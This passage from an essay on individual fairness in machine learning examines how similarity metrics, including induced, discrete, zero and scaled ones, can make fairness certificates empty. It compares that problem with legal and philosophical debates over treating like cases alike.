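They measured this effect in 2020 on four datasets. One was for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and another for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. A third contained Chicago police scores for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The fourth, called Seizure, was for detecting epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings of 178 readings each. For each dataset they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, a simpler model that computes a probability from a weighted sum of the features.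 They took the metric's weights from the logistic regression and rescaled them to average 1. Each prediction used 100,000 noisy copies. With that many copies, the probability that the predictions for any given pair of people exceed the permitted distance by more than 0.01 is about 0.00018.

On the Seizure dataset, the network was right 96.6% of the time and the logistic regression 82.2%. With Gaussian smoothing, the network's accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original for metrics with p = 1 and p = 2. Laplace smoothing did worse, because it more often queried the network about people very unlike the one it was scoring.

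This result is weaker support for fair lending or policing than it looks. On the other three datasets, which concern income, crime and policing, the unsmoothed network's accuracy was within 1.5% of the logistic regression's, so there was little extra accuracy for smoothing to preserve. The accuracy figures also come from taking the more likely answer as the decision, which reintroduces a cutoff. Yeom and Fredrikson acknowledge that this is incompatible with the fairness guarantee, which holds only for the probabilities themselves. They therefore also reported the average probability that each model gave to the correct answer.

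More recently, Zhang and Sun built the guarantee into training. They start from a network that a verifier has proved fair and update it only in ways that keep it fair. They report high accuracy, with much less computation than an earlier approach that verified the network during training. But their guarantee covers only changes to sensitive attributes, so it does not replace a guarantee for a metric that compares people on all their features.

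### Weights taken from another trained model

The metric in these experiments came from a trained model, but this does not make the test circular for the neural network. The logistic regression determined the metric's weights, which would have been the same whatever the network's outputs were. The original network had no guarantee of passing, which is why it needed smoothing.

A certificate for the logistic regression itself would be circular. The probabilities the model gives two people never differ by more than a quarter of the weighted sum of the differences in their features, and the rescaling multiplied the weights by at least 0.5. The model therefore passes automatically under the metric with p = 1.

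The network's certificate is still only as good as the logistic regression behind the metric. Yeom and Fredrikson used the regression's weights in the metric because a feature with little weight is less likely to be predictive. But a feature can predict past outcomes because past decisions were unfair. If lenders used to give people in some districts worse terms, and more of those people defaulted as a result, both models may learn to rely on postcode. The logistic regression then gives postcode a large weight, so the network can use it under the metric. Yeom and Fredrikson leave this weakness to the people who judge the metric, and Eva identified the same weakness in letting a second algorithm decide who is similar.

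Choosing among metrics can also make the test circular. A lender could train fifty logistic regressions on slightly different data, derive a metric from each, and submit one under which its network passes. The lender would then be using the network's outputs to choose the metric, even though it built none of the fifty from those outputs.

The scale of the distances alone can make an audit partly circular, as Ding, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*. They studied audits that set the permitted difference between predictions from distances inside each model's own learned representation of the data. A model that spreads its representations further apart gets a larger allowance, so its fairness score improves even if its predictions stay the same. When they instead set the allowance once, from reference data, and applied it to all the models, some of the apparent advantages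 disappeared. On medical data, some rival methods at times showed less bias than their own method.

### When disclosure becomes a test

The same d_h can therefore support a worthless certificate and a useful disclosure. To issue a certificate, the auditor takes the metric as given and checks the inequality, which always holds. A disclosure is useful because people go beyond this check to examine the metric itself, and may reject it.

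The openly discriminating lender's induced metric puts the two groups 0.80 apart. A panel asked whether two equally reliable borrowers should be that far apart because of their group would say no. If such a panel rejects unfair metrics more often than fair ones, its approval is evidence that a metric is fair, with a likelihood ratio above 1.

That depends on whether the panel can recognise a bad metric. Yeom and Fredrikson's experiments measured accuracy and confidence and involved no human judges, so they did not test this. A panel can easily discuss two weights, but the Seizure metric has 178, and a panel that cannot follow them may approve whatever it receives. The lender also should not appoint the panel or choose which one of many candidate metrics the panel sees.

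When a lender retrains its model, the regulator can keep the metric that a panel approved instead of computing a new one, and the retrained model can fail the fairness test.

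## Other metrics that pass every model

A regulator who fixes the metric before looking at any model avoids the circularity of taking it from the model's own outputs. Every model can still pass the test, because some fixed metrics rule nothing out, and even a sound metric can stop constraining models if someone multiplies its distances by a large enough number.

### The discrete metric

The discrete metric puts each person at distance 0 from themselves and at distance 1 from everybody else. In a 2022 preprint, Räz showed (Proposition 7) that every model is individually fair under this metric if output distances never exceed 1, as is true of the statistical distance, and the recorded features identify each person uniquely. The 2023 journal version gives a full proof (Proposition 29) and defines unique identification as meaning that any two people have different recorded features. Räz suggests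 a complete DNA sequence, a picture of the face or fingerprints as unique identifiers.

To prove it, take two different people with recorded features p and q. The features identify people uniquely, so p and q differ and d(p, q) = 1. The output distance is at most 1 whatever the model M does. Therefore

D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ 1 = d(p, q).

All six pairs of loan applicants pass. The lender with a cutoff at a capacity of 0.50 also passes, though it failed under the capacity metric for approving Ben outright and refusing Dee.

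A model that sees only the recorded features passes under the discrete metric even if those features don't uniquely identify people, because it gives the same output to any two people whose features are identical. If the features do identify each person uniquely, a lender can also treat each applicant however it likes and still describe the result as a function of their features.

The limit on output distances matters more. The ratio-based measure that Dwork and colleagues considered has no upper limit. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's probabilities of the same outcome. The lender refuses Ana with probability 0.10 and Ben with probability 0.70, a ratio of 7. The natural logarithm of 7 is 1.95, which exceeds the discrete metric's distance of 1, so the pair fails. The pair would pass under a metric that put every two people 2 apart.

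For the statistical distance, the discrete metric is the smallest metric that passes every model. A model h passes under d only if d is at least as large as the induced metric d_h on every pair. For any two people, some model always approves one and always refuses the other, so its induced metric puts them 1 apart. A metric that passes every model must therefore put any two people at least 1 apart.

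The discrete metric does not depend on any model. A regulator could specify it before any lender existed, and an investigation into the source of the distances would find nothing wrong. But every model passes under this metric, whether fair or unfair, so choosing a metric independently of the model is not enough to make a pass more informative than one under d_h.

An auditor can at least detect this fault from the distances. If any two people are less than 1 apart, some model could fail. But this condition is very easy to meet. A metric that puts every two people 0.99 apart meets it, yet under that metric a model fails only if it gives one person a loan with near certainty and another almost no chance of one.

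### Multiplying the distances

Written with a constant factor, here called L, the condition is

D(h(x), h(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y).

*Towards Fair Predictions* uses this form, and *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) notes that a higher L loosens the constraint. If the tester can choose L after seeing the model, nearly any model can pass.

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) explain why in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*. If L is the largest ratio of output distance to distance between the people among all pairs in a finite dataset, every pair satisfies the inequality. The ratios for the four applicants under the capacity metric are as follows:

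| Pair | Capacity metric d | Output distance D | Ratio D/d | Limit when L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Ana and Cal | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 6.00 |
| Ana and Dee | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 5.40 |
| Ben and Cal | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0 | 5.40 |
| Ben and Dee | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 4.80 |
| Cal and Dee | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.60 |

The smallest L that works is 12, and the pair Ana and Ben determines it. Output distances never exceed 1, so limits of 4.80 or 6.00 have no effect, and any two applicants whose capacities differ by more than about 0.083 can receive any outcomes. The condition constrains the lender only for Ana and Ben and for Cal and Dee, and it allows a gap of 0.60 within each pair. A lender could pass by approving Cal for certain, Ana with probability 0.60, Dee with probability 0.40 and Ben never, even though Cal has the lowest capacity of the four and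 Ben the second highest.

The openly discriminating lender, who gives Ana and Dee 0.90 and Ben and Cal 0.10, passes only if L is at least 16. At L = 20 every model passes, because the closest pairs are 0.05 apart and 20 × 0.05 = 1, which makes the scaled metric at least as large as the discrete metric for every pair. In any finite population where no two people are at distance zero, every model passes once L reaches 1 divided by the smallest distance.

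People at distance zero are the exception. If a fifth applicant had Ana's capacity of 0.80 but only a 30% chance of a loan, the model would fail for every L, because L times zero is zero. A metric that puts many pairs at distance zero is therefore harder to manipulate this way. But a lender could add 0.001 to the distance between every two different people, and every model would then pass with L = 1,000.

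The smallest L is useful as a measurement. The competitor who approves people in proportion to their capacity has a smallest L of 1, so the lender's 12 shows how much further it departs from the same metric. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the ratio this way and call a model fair only if the figure is at most 1. They take the 99th percentile of the ratios instead of the maximum because it is more stable. Among 1,000 people, this ignores roughly 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs, which may include some of the people with the strongest complaints.

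A limit of 1 also means little until somebody fixes the scale of d. Dwork and colleagues saw this as a weakness of the statistical distance, which requires a metric scaled so that very similar people are close to 0 apart and very dissimilar people close to 1. Most of the judgements that Ilvento proposes to collect cannot supply this scale, because multiplying every distance by 12 doesn't change whether a is closer to b or to c. The scale therefore depends on the few distances that the arbiter states as numbers.

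Ding and colleagues prove a related result for audits that allow a fixed difference between predictions. As the allowance grows, the share of pairs that exceed it and the average excess can only fall or stay the same. They also show that using a separate allowance for each of two models cannot reverse their ranking by average excess if the gap between them under a shared allowance is larger than a certain bound. That bound depends on how far the separate allowances are from the shared one.

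### The zero metric

A regulator might choose small distances because large ones make the test too easy. The zero metric is the extreme case, with everyone at distance 0 from everyone else. Only constant models pass under it, so the lender must give all four applicants the same chance of a loan.

The chance can be zero, as in Universal Rejection, a case from Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) in which a college admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant. Applicants who would have done well at college can rightly complain of unfairness, but the system, like any constant model, satisfies individual fairness under every metric, including one that describes the applicants' abilities perfectly. The condition only compares applicants with one another, so a model can satisfy it without giving any of them what they ought to receive.

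In Fleisher's other example, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending starts out individually fair, and its creators then raise everyone's score by the same large amount. The differences between scores stay the same, so the system still passes. One can construct any number of similar cases by making everyone worse off by an equal amount for no good reason.

One could reply that the rejected applicants have suffered some injustice other than unfairness. Fleisher finds this unconvincing, partly because many accounts of fairness require that treatment be justifiable to the person who receives it. Eva avoids the problem by treating the inequality as a necessary condition for fairness, which an unfair model may also satisfy. Ben-David and colleagues argue that notions of fairness should be based on comparisons. On that view, Universal Rejection is a poor target for an individual fairness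 test, because no applicant did better than any other.

The zero metric makes a gap in the definition seriously harmful, because it forces the lender to treat everyone the same. Suppose each applicant's capacity is the probability that they will repay, and the lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default. On average it gains 0.40 by lending to Ana and 0.25 by lending to Ben, and loses 1.10 on Cal and 0.95 on Dee. Under the capacity metric, the most profitable model that passes approves Ana with probability 0.45 and Ben with probability 0.40, and refuses the other two. Under the stricter zero metric, the lender must choose one approval probability for all four. Lending to all of them loses money, so it refuses everyone, which takes away Ana and Ben's chance of a loan without helping Cal or Dee.

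A stricter metric can also hurt people when they want different things. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) shows that in that case, individual fairness may give worse outcomes to the people it is meant to protect. For example, two equally reliable borrowers might want different kinds of loan, but a distance of zero between them requires the lender to offer each kind to both with the same probability.

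Ilvento's method for learning a metric is meant to produce estimates that never exceed the true distances. The zero metric meets that standard, so Ilvento also considers how much of the true metric an estimate preserves. An estimate is "nontrivial" to a given degree if a stated fraction of pairs keep at least a stated fraction of their true distance, for example if half of all pairs keep at least 80%.

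Eva's reverse condition requires that dissimilar people receive dissimilar treatment. Under the capacity metric, Universal Rejection would fail this condition because Ana and Cal are 0.50 apart but get the same outcome. Under the discrete metric, no model for three or more applicants would pass, because three people cannot all be at output distance 1 from one another when the only outcomes are approval and refusal. Under the zero metric, however, Universal Rejection would satisfy both the reverse condition and the original one.

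### Two meanings of "trivial metric"

Räz uses "trivial metric" only for the zero metric, which passes only constant models. Dwork and Ilvento use the term for any metric whose only values are 0 and 1. This also includes the discrete metric, which passes every model. Their theorems for tasks with nontrivial metrics therefore exclude all metrics of this kind.

Some of the metrics in between are informative. Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that a metric they call trivial may contain significant information about which people are equivalent. Suppose a regulator puts Ana and Ben at distance 0, Cal and Dee at distance 0, and every other pair at distance 1. The original lender fails on both pairs at distance 0, while a lender who approves Ana and Ben and refuses Cal and Dee passes.

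### How much the data record about each person

Räz argues that other metrics can share the discrete metric's weakness, depending on how much weight they put on the features that distinguish one person from another. If the data record a single fact that is the same for everybody, every model gives everyone the same output. If they record one yes-or-no fact, a metric can separate at most two groups. With very detailed data, it can separate everyone.

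An ordinary metric can gradually start to pass every model as features are added to it. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the sum of their differences on every recorded feature, and Ana and Ben differ by 0.05 in capacity. If the lender records 19 more features and they differ by 0.05 on each, they are now 1 apart, and the lender can approve one and refuse the other and still pass. This happens even though each difference is small and nobody has looked at the model's outputs. Each new feature can increase the distance but never reduce it, while the output distance stays capped at 1.

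Detailed data also make it easier to find a difference that matches whatever the model did. The openly discriminating lender favours Ana and Dee over Ben and Cal. A yes-or-no feature assigned to each of the four by coin toss has a one in eight chance of dividing them this way. With 20 such features, there is a 93% chance that at least one does. The lender can then give that feature a large weight in the metric and point to a real difference between the people it approved and those it refused. A single feature will rarely match the decisions for thousands of applicants, but a combination of many features might.

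This bears on a disagreement about whether individual fairness means assessing people as individuals. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns considers the idea that people deserve to have their cases assessed one by one. By that standard, even a supposedly individually fair model can be unjust, because it still generalises between people who share features. Räz replies that with rich enough features no two people are the same, so individual fairness becomes a kind of individualized justice. This reply shows that the fairness condition allows case-by-case assessment, but not that it requires it. A lender who gives each applicant a random number without assessing anyone also passes under the discrete metric.

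### "Almost empty"

Räz concludes that individual fairness is "almost empty" without substantive restrictions on the metric and the features. The obvious reply is that Dwork and colleagues always meant the metric to supply the substantive judgment about who is similar to whom. If so, the discrete metric is a bad way to make that judgment, but it is no reason to avoid making one.

Fleisher gives two cases in which the moral verdict depends entirely on the answer to that question. One university's model learns from past admissions to prefer white applicants, and it predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. Another university adds points to black applicants' test scores to account for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, and a model trained on its past admissions learns to admit more black applicants. In each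 case someone can construct a metric under which the model is individually fair. Accepting one metric and rejecting the other requires a judgement about when it is fair to take race into account, which the inequality that defines individual fairness cannot supply.

Räz grants that making people state their choices about fairness explicitly has merit, but sees no reason why they should have to state them as distances. In some settings the order of the applicants may matter as much as the distances between them, and a metric does not protect that order. Räz recommends adding requirements such as preserving this order where they fit, and combining individual fairness with suitable group measures.

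The reply is a sound defense of the definition, which was never supposed to work without a good metric, but not of a certificate that omits the metric, since the omitted metric could be the discrete one. If the metric were published, readers would spot the discrete metric at once, because it treats Ana and Ben as complete opposites. They would take longer to notice the same effect in a capacity metric multiplied by 20, or in a sum over several hundred features.

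## The same circle in the principle of treating like cases alike

Räz complains that individual fairness is "almost empty." Before machine learning existed, philosophers and lawyers had made the same complaint about the principle behind it, that one should treat like cases alike. They had also seen the problem with letting a law's own categories determine who is alike.

The principle goes back to Aristotle, who understood it as a claim about proportion. *Constitutional Law and Equality* contrasts this with the idea that all people are equal because they share a common humanity, which may come from the Stoics and had little echo in Aristotle. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, illustrates the proportion with votes. If a state gives weight to votes according to rationality, then for any two citizens P and Q,

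(rationality of P) / (rationality of Q) = (weight of P's vote) / (weight of Q's vote).

A state could weight votes in proportion to rationality, so that a citizen who is twice as rational gets a vote that counts double and equally rational citizens get equal votes. This would treat like cases alike, but the principle gives no reason to choose rationality as the measure. Weighting votes by wealth or height would satisfy it just as well, which is why philosophers call the principle formal.

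Aristotle's proportion is stricter than individual fairness. The competitor who approves each applicant with a probability equal to their capacity satisfies both. The model that approves each applicant with a probability of one minus their capacity is individually fair under the capacity metric but violates the proportion, because Cal has less than half of Ana's capacity and more than three times her chance of a loan.

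But the stricter formula is just as easy to satisfy with a bad standard. If the original lender defines an applicant's merit as their probability of approval, Ana has three times Ben's merit and gets three times his chance, as the proportion requires.

### When a law's own categories determine who is alike

American courts read the constitutional guarantee of equal protection as requiring that all "similarly situated" people be treated alike. Many statutes give benefits to some people and not others, so a court needs a way to tell who is similarly situated.

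In *The Equal Protection of the Laws* (1949), Tussman and tenBroek considered the simplest answer, that people are similarly situated if they are "similar in the possession of the classifying trait". Suppose a state taxes left-handed people at a higher rate. All left-handed people share the classifying trait and pay the same rate, and so do all right-handed people, so by this definition the law treats similarly situated people alike. Tussman and tenBroek concluded that "any classification whatsoever would be reasonable by this test".

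Their argument corresponds step by step to the proof that every model passes under its own induced metric.

| Step | Equal protection | Individual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement | Treat similarly situated people alike | D(h(x), h(y)) ≤ d(x, y) |
| The standard of likeness | People are similarly situated if they share the trait by which the law classifies | d = d_h |
| Why nobody can complain | The law treats people differently only if they differ in that trait | The outputs for two people differ by exactly d_h |
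| The result | Every classification is reasonable | Every model passes |

The match is exact for a law that sorts people into two classes and treats the classes differently. Such a law is a model with two possible outputs, and its induced metric separates people exactly as the classifying trait does. Other laws define more classes than they need, for example by setting the same tax rate for two of three income bands. A metric based on the classifying trait then separates some pairs of people whom the law treats alike. It is larger than the induced metric on those pairs, so the law still passes.

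Officials can apply such a law with perfect consistency. Waldron gives the example of a police department with a minimum height for recruits. The department treats short men and short women the same, but the rule excludes a larger share of women. Consistent application doesn't show that height is a fair basis for choosing recruits.

### *Varnum v. Brien*

The Iowa Supreme Court used this argument to help settle a preliminary question in *Varnum v. Brien* (2009). Six same-sex couples had asked a county official for marriage licences. The official refused because the legislature had amended the marriage statute in 1998 to recognise only marriages between a man and a woman. The couples sued under the equal protection guarantee in Iowa's constitution.

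The county argued that the court did not need to examine the reasons for the statute. Under a threshold test that Iowa courts had used before, plaintiffs must first show that they are similarly situated to the people whom the law treats better. If they can't, the case ends. The county said that same-sex couples could not "procreate naturally" and that the statute therefore only treated different people differently.

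The court replied that it could not decide who was similarly situated just by looking at the trait the legislature had used to classify people, and it quoted Tussman and tenBroek in support. It also refused to require that plaintiffs be identical in every way to the people the law favours. No two people are, so nearly every claim would fail at the threshold, and the requirement would have the same effect as the discrete metric.

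Instead, the court compared the couples with respect to the purposes of the law, which it drew from earlier opinions about marriage. Marriage law gives couples an institutional basis for defining their rights and responsibilities towards each other, and it recognises their committed relationship. The plaintiffs were in committed relationships and many were raising families, so the court found them similarly situated "in every important respect, but for their sexual orientation". That difference could not defeat their claim, because "under this circular approach, all distinctions would evade equal protection review".

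After the couples passed the threshold, the court still had to consider whether the state could justify treating them differently before it held the statute unconstitutional. Individual fairness has no such second stage. If two applicants are close under d, the lender cannot defend a large gap in their treatment by giving a good reason for it. Any good reason must already be part of d, so a mistake in the metric is harder to correct later.

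In a footnote, the Iowa Supreme Court questioned whether the threshold test was useful at all. In some earlier cases, the court had considered the state's interests and how well the classification served them at the threshold stage. It thought this was almost inevitable if the test was to have any real value, and it urged caution about using the test in future.

A law's purposes are a useful guide only if a court can identify them without relying on the classification. One interest the county put forward was promoting the traditional notion of marriage. If the purpose of the law were to keep marriage between a man and a woman, same-sex couples would again be dissimilar by definition. A lender could likewise claim that its purpose is to serve the kind of customer its model approves. The court took the purposes of marriage law from opinions going back to 1866, long before the 1998 amendment,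 so the judges who wrote them could not have tailored those purposes to defend it.

Philosophers guard against the same move in moral argument. Waldron imagines the only redheaded guest at a party, who announces that redheads should always get a double helping of cake. He may be willing to extend this rule to other redheads. But for Waldron, a judgment is universalizable only if the person's criterion of relevant similarity is "not dictated by the conclusion he wants to reach". The guest chose red hair because it gets him more cake. The lender's induced metric fails this condition too, because the lender chose the distances to match the treatment it wants to defend.

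### Westen's case against equality

Tussman and tenBroek objected to one way of deciding who is alike. The legal scholar Westen went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that the principle of treating likes alike is empty without some outside values to determine who is alike, and superfluous once we have them. Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

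1. No two people are alike in every respect, and any two people are alike in some respect. "Alike" must therefore mean morally alike in a particular respect.
2. Moral likeness is not a fact of nature. To say that people are morally alike is to rely on a standard, and this standard is a rule that specifies certain treatment for certain people.
3. Anyone who applies the rule to each person will already have treated like people alike and unlike people differently.
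4. The idea of equality therefore adds nothing to the rule.

The two readings that Westen rejects in the first step correspond to two of the extreme metrics. If people must be alike in every respect to count as alike, the principle applies to nobody, as under the discrete metric. If being alike in any one respect is enough, the principle requires treating everyone the same, as under the zero metric.

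Cohen's *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?* puts Westen's point in the language of the courts, arguing that a judge cannot determine from the principle of equality whether people who are treated differently are similarly situated. The title alludes to Gertrude Stein's remark about Oakland that "there is no there there".

Räz argues that individual fairness needs a standard from elsewhere, much as Westen does in the first half of his argument about treating like cases alike. The second half would be more damaging, because if Westen is right, even a regulator with an excellent metric could discard the fairness condition and lose nothing.

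### Whether a metric tells a lender how to treat anyone

Some standards do make the comparison unnecessary. Suppose a regulator knows the right probability of approval for each applicant, and it equals the applicant's capacity to repay. This rule also determines who is alike, because two applicants are as similar as the probabilities it gives them. But the regulator doesn't need to test a model under this metric. It can catch more errors by comparing the model's probabilities directly with the right ones. The model that sets each probability to one minus the applicant's capacity passes under the metric, although it gives the wrong probability to everyone whose capacity isn't exactly 0.50.

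However, a regulator can have a metric without having such a rule, because, as Dwork and colleagues remark, a metric need not determine a classifier. The capacity metric limits Ben's chance of a loan only in relation to other people's chances. If Ana's chance is 0.90, Ben's must be between 0.85 and 0.95, but if hers is 0.20, his must be between 0.15 and 0.25.

No list of what each person is owed could replace the fairness condition. Suppose a list gave each person a set of permitted probabilities, and a model were fair under d exactly when it gave everyone a probability from their own set. A model that gives everyone the same probability is fair under every metric, whatever that probability is, so each person's set would have to include every probability from 0 to 1. But then every model would satisfy the list, including the original lender's, which fails under the capacity metric. Such a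 list can exist only if every model is fair under d.

Westen's second step therefore fails for individual fairness, because a metric can determine who is alike without specifying how to treat them. D'Amato (1983) argued in *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?* that one counterexample would defeat Westen's thesis, which Westen had presented as logically tight, and individual fairness appears to be such a counterexample.

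Westen could still answer that the metric and the inequality together make up a rule about permitted differences, and that calling this rule "equality" adds nothing to it. He argues this way in a later book, *Speaking of Equality* (1990), which Waldron reviews. There Westen accepts that some principles compare people with one another, but denies that they need to refer to equality. In his view, the important question is what should be proportionate to what. This answer preserves his claim about the word "equality" but weakens it as an objection to individual fairness, because the rule still restricts the lender by comparing people, whatever it is called.

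Under the induced metric, by contrast, Westen's charge that equality is empty is correct. In his account, equality means only that people whom a rule requires us to treat alike should be treated alike under that rule. That rule might still be a good one, but d_h replaces it with the model's actual behaviour, so the requirement becomes that the model treat people alike if it treats them alike.

### Is equality still necessary?

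Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. He still considered it necessary, because no other concept shows that treating people differently matters.

The four loan applicants largely support this reply. A lender could accept the capacity metric, agree that Ana and Ben are only 0.05 apart, and still see nothing wrong with a gap of 0.60 between their chances. The metric describes the applicants, but objecting to the gap also requires the fairness condition. Chemerinsky's "only" is too strong, however, because under a rule that entitled Ben to a 75% chance, the 30% he got would be wrong whatever chance Ana had. When nobody knows what chance Ben deserves, he has to rely on the comparison with her.

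Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, answered that the emptiness of equality is part of its meaning, and that people become confused because they neglect this meaning. His concern also applies to fairness certificates, which borrowers like Ben can easily misread. Chemerinsky denied that such problems are inherent in the concept of equality, and much of the trouble with certificates does come from leaving out the metric.

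Burton instead applied Westen's method to rules. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Suppose one state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, and another makes it a crime to hang any person, including the governor. Both acts could express a political opinion and both harm the governor's interests, but the amendment's wording doesn't determine which of these similarities matters. Burton says we decide by comparing the acts with clear cases. Hanging an effigy is more like giving a speech against the governor's policies, and hanging the governor is more like killing one's spouse.

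Adding another rule does not avoid these comparisons. American courts may uphold a law that restricts speech if it is necessary to protect a "compelling state interest". Burton says this amounts to holding that free expression is more important than a state's law unless the law is more important. A judge would need another rule to decide what is important, and then another to interpret that one. Rules therefore depend on judgments of likeness, just as equality depends on rules. If this dependence makes equality empty, it makes rules empty too, and lawyers would have to give up both. Burton concludes that the method proves too much, but accepts that arguments from equality often beg the question.

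Westen's original article contains a partial answer, which Burton acknowledges. In a footnote, Westen allows that some formal concepts are handy or even indispensable. He objects to equality because people don't realise it is derivative, and so let it distort their decisions. Burton replies that people make the same mistake about rights, and that Westen offers no evidence that equality confuses them more than rights do.

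In individual fairness, Burton's argument applies to producing d, which requires difficult judgments about what is important. Once d and D are numbers, a computer can check the inequality without making such judgments. Ilvento's arbiter makes them by comparing people, without starting from a formula. Burton describes a similar process in the common law, where judges compare cases and the rules emerge from the comparisons. Judgments of likeness can therefore come before the standard, which reverses Westen's order. This doesn't support the induced metric, because a lender computes it from the model's outputs without anyone judging whether two applicants are alike.

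### Equality as a reason for choosing a standard

Westen tells people to argue about the standard instead of about equality. Waldron considers this good but limited advice, and asks how they should choose the standard. His main example is Israel's distribution of gas masks during the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991. The government issued masks to its citizens but not to residents of the occupied territories, where some missiles had also landed, and said there were not enough for everybody.

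A government could give priority to citizens, to emergency workers or to the people most vulnerable to an attack. It could apply any of these rules consistently, so the formal principle does not favour one over another. Waldron believes a deeper idea of equality does, namely equal concern for the interests of everyone the government rules.

Giving masks to emergency workers helps even people who go without, because rescuers are more likely to reach them after an attack. Giving masks to the most vulnerable makes people's chances more equal. In Waldron's illustration, people with a sealed room have a 10% chance of harm in a chemical attack and people without one a 50% chance, which a mask would reduce to nearly 10%. Giving priority to citizens offers noncitizens no benefit. Equal concern therefore counts against the citizens-first rule, but it does not settle the choice between the other two.

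The same idea could help a regulator choose a similarity metric. It counts against the openly discriminating lender's metric, which would be hard to justify to reliable borrowers in the disfavoured group. It might not rule out several other metrics, such as one based on current income and one based on repayment history, and the regulator would need further reasons to choose between them.

Westen, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, would answer that equal concern is the concern everybody is owed, so the word "equal" is redundant. Waldron grants that one can drop the word but sees no reason to, since people have long used it to deny that some people are worth more than others. With or without the word, the regulator has a substantive reason to reject some metrics, and the formal principle cannot provide one.

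### How the complaint reached machine learning

Binns raised the problem for fair machine learning in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, which traces individual fairness to Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency and cites the charge that this conception is "empty". He notes that a trained model is generally already consistent in one sense, because it gives the same output for the same input. But two people from different groups count as similar only if the comparison leaves out their group membership. The principle of consistency can't explain why group membership should be left out, or why some other similarity matters more.

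Binns turns to egalitarian political philosophy for the missing standard. One version, luck egalitarianism, holds that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. Binns argues that a metric's designer already makes moral judgments of this kind when deciding which features to count.

One of his examples is a bank whose records show that men have repaid loans more often than women. Suppose the bank finds that its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it considers these causes unjust, it can adjust the women's records before measuring similarity, so that a woman with a few more late payments than a man may count as equally creditworthy. If it concludes instead that the difference came from personal choices, it can compare the records without adjustment. Either metric lets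 the bank claim that it treats like applicants alike. To choose between them, the bank has to decide what caused the late payments and whether borrowers should bear the consequences.

Binns adds that other people can challenge these assumptions and question whether the bank should have the power to make them. A man who loses a loan under the adjusted metric might argue that the clerks were never more lenient with men, and the bank's records could prove him right. If the bank had copied the metric from its model's outputs, it would have made no claim about the clerks for him to disprove.

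## Metrics in use that depend partly on a model

Few banks would openly take a similarity metric from their model's own outputs. Metrics in use are more likely to depend on a model only in part, for example because they come from an older score or from features a neural network has learned. Some unfair models can still fail under such a metric, but others pass because the metric has the same faults they do.

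### An earlier score as the metric

Dwork and colleagues note that colleges, advertisers and lenders already use metrics, and give credit scores as the example for loans. A credit score is an obvious candidate for d because it already exists and usually comes from a bureau rather than the lender.

Let g(x) be a person's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let the metric be

d_g(x, y) = |g(x) − g(y)|.

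Without the rescaling, two people one point apart on a scale of several hundred points would be at distance 1, and the lender could treat them as differently as it liked.

For a model h that gives each person a probability of approval, h is fair under d_g exactly when h(x) = φ(g(x)) for some function φ that satisfies

|φ(s) − φ(t)| ≤ |s − t|

for any two scores s and t. Such a function is non-expansive, meaning that it never moves two scores further apart. The same rule determined which other models pass under an induced metric, and the reason is the same. A passing model must treat people with equal scores identically, so its output is some function φ of the score. The inequality for φ is then just the fairness condition for two people with scores s and t.

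This argument does not require g to be accurate. Suppose the bureau scores Ana and Dee at their true capacity to repay, but subtracts 0.30 from the score of everyone in Ben and Cal's group.

| Applicant | Capacity to repay | Bureau's score g |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Cal | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Dee | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A lender who approves each applicant with a probability equal to the score passes, although Ben's chance is 0.35 below Ana's. The competitor, who corrects the bureau's mistake by approving people in proportion to their true capacity, fails because the approval probabilities for Ben and Dee differ by 0.40, while the two are only 0.10 apart under d_g.

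Some unfair models fail under this metric. The original lender, who gives Ana 0.90, Ben and Cal 0.30, and Dee 0.80, fails on three of the six pairs, and so does the openly discriminating lender. A lender fails by widening the bureau's gaps or treating people with equal scores differently, but not by only reproducing the bureau's own bias.

The metric depends more closely on the lender's model if g is last year's version of that model. Suppose that version gave Ana and Dee 0.90 and Ben and Cal 0.10. This year's model passes if it repeats those numbers, but fails if the lender reforms it to approve people in proportion to their capacity, because the old model put Ana and Dee at distance zero.

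### Folding an accurate score

An accurate score does not solve the problem, because the lender still chooses φ. Räz starts from a model whose scores are fair and looks for non-expansive functions that a lender could use to harm a particular group. Lowering all the scores or reversing the scale affects everyone. A folding map is more selective. For an interval from a to b, it is

- φ(s) = s, if s is below a
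- φ(s) = 2a − s, if s is between a and b
- φ(s) = s − 2(b − a), if s is above b.

As an example, we can fold the scores of four new applicants on the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The map reverses the scores inside the interval and lowers every score above it by the same amount, so there is no jump at either end.

| Applicant | Score g | Chance of a loan after folding |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | 0.2 | 0.2 |
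| Gus | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hal | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ida | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Hal is a better risk than Gus but now has half Gus's chance of a loan. The model still passes, because no two applicants are further apart than before. Gus and Hal were 0.2 apart and still are, while Fay and Ida were 0.6 apart and are now 0.2 apart. Räz proves that this holds for every folding map. It holds because a small change in the score always changes the output by the same amount, up or down, so the output can never change by more than the score did.

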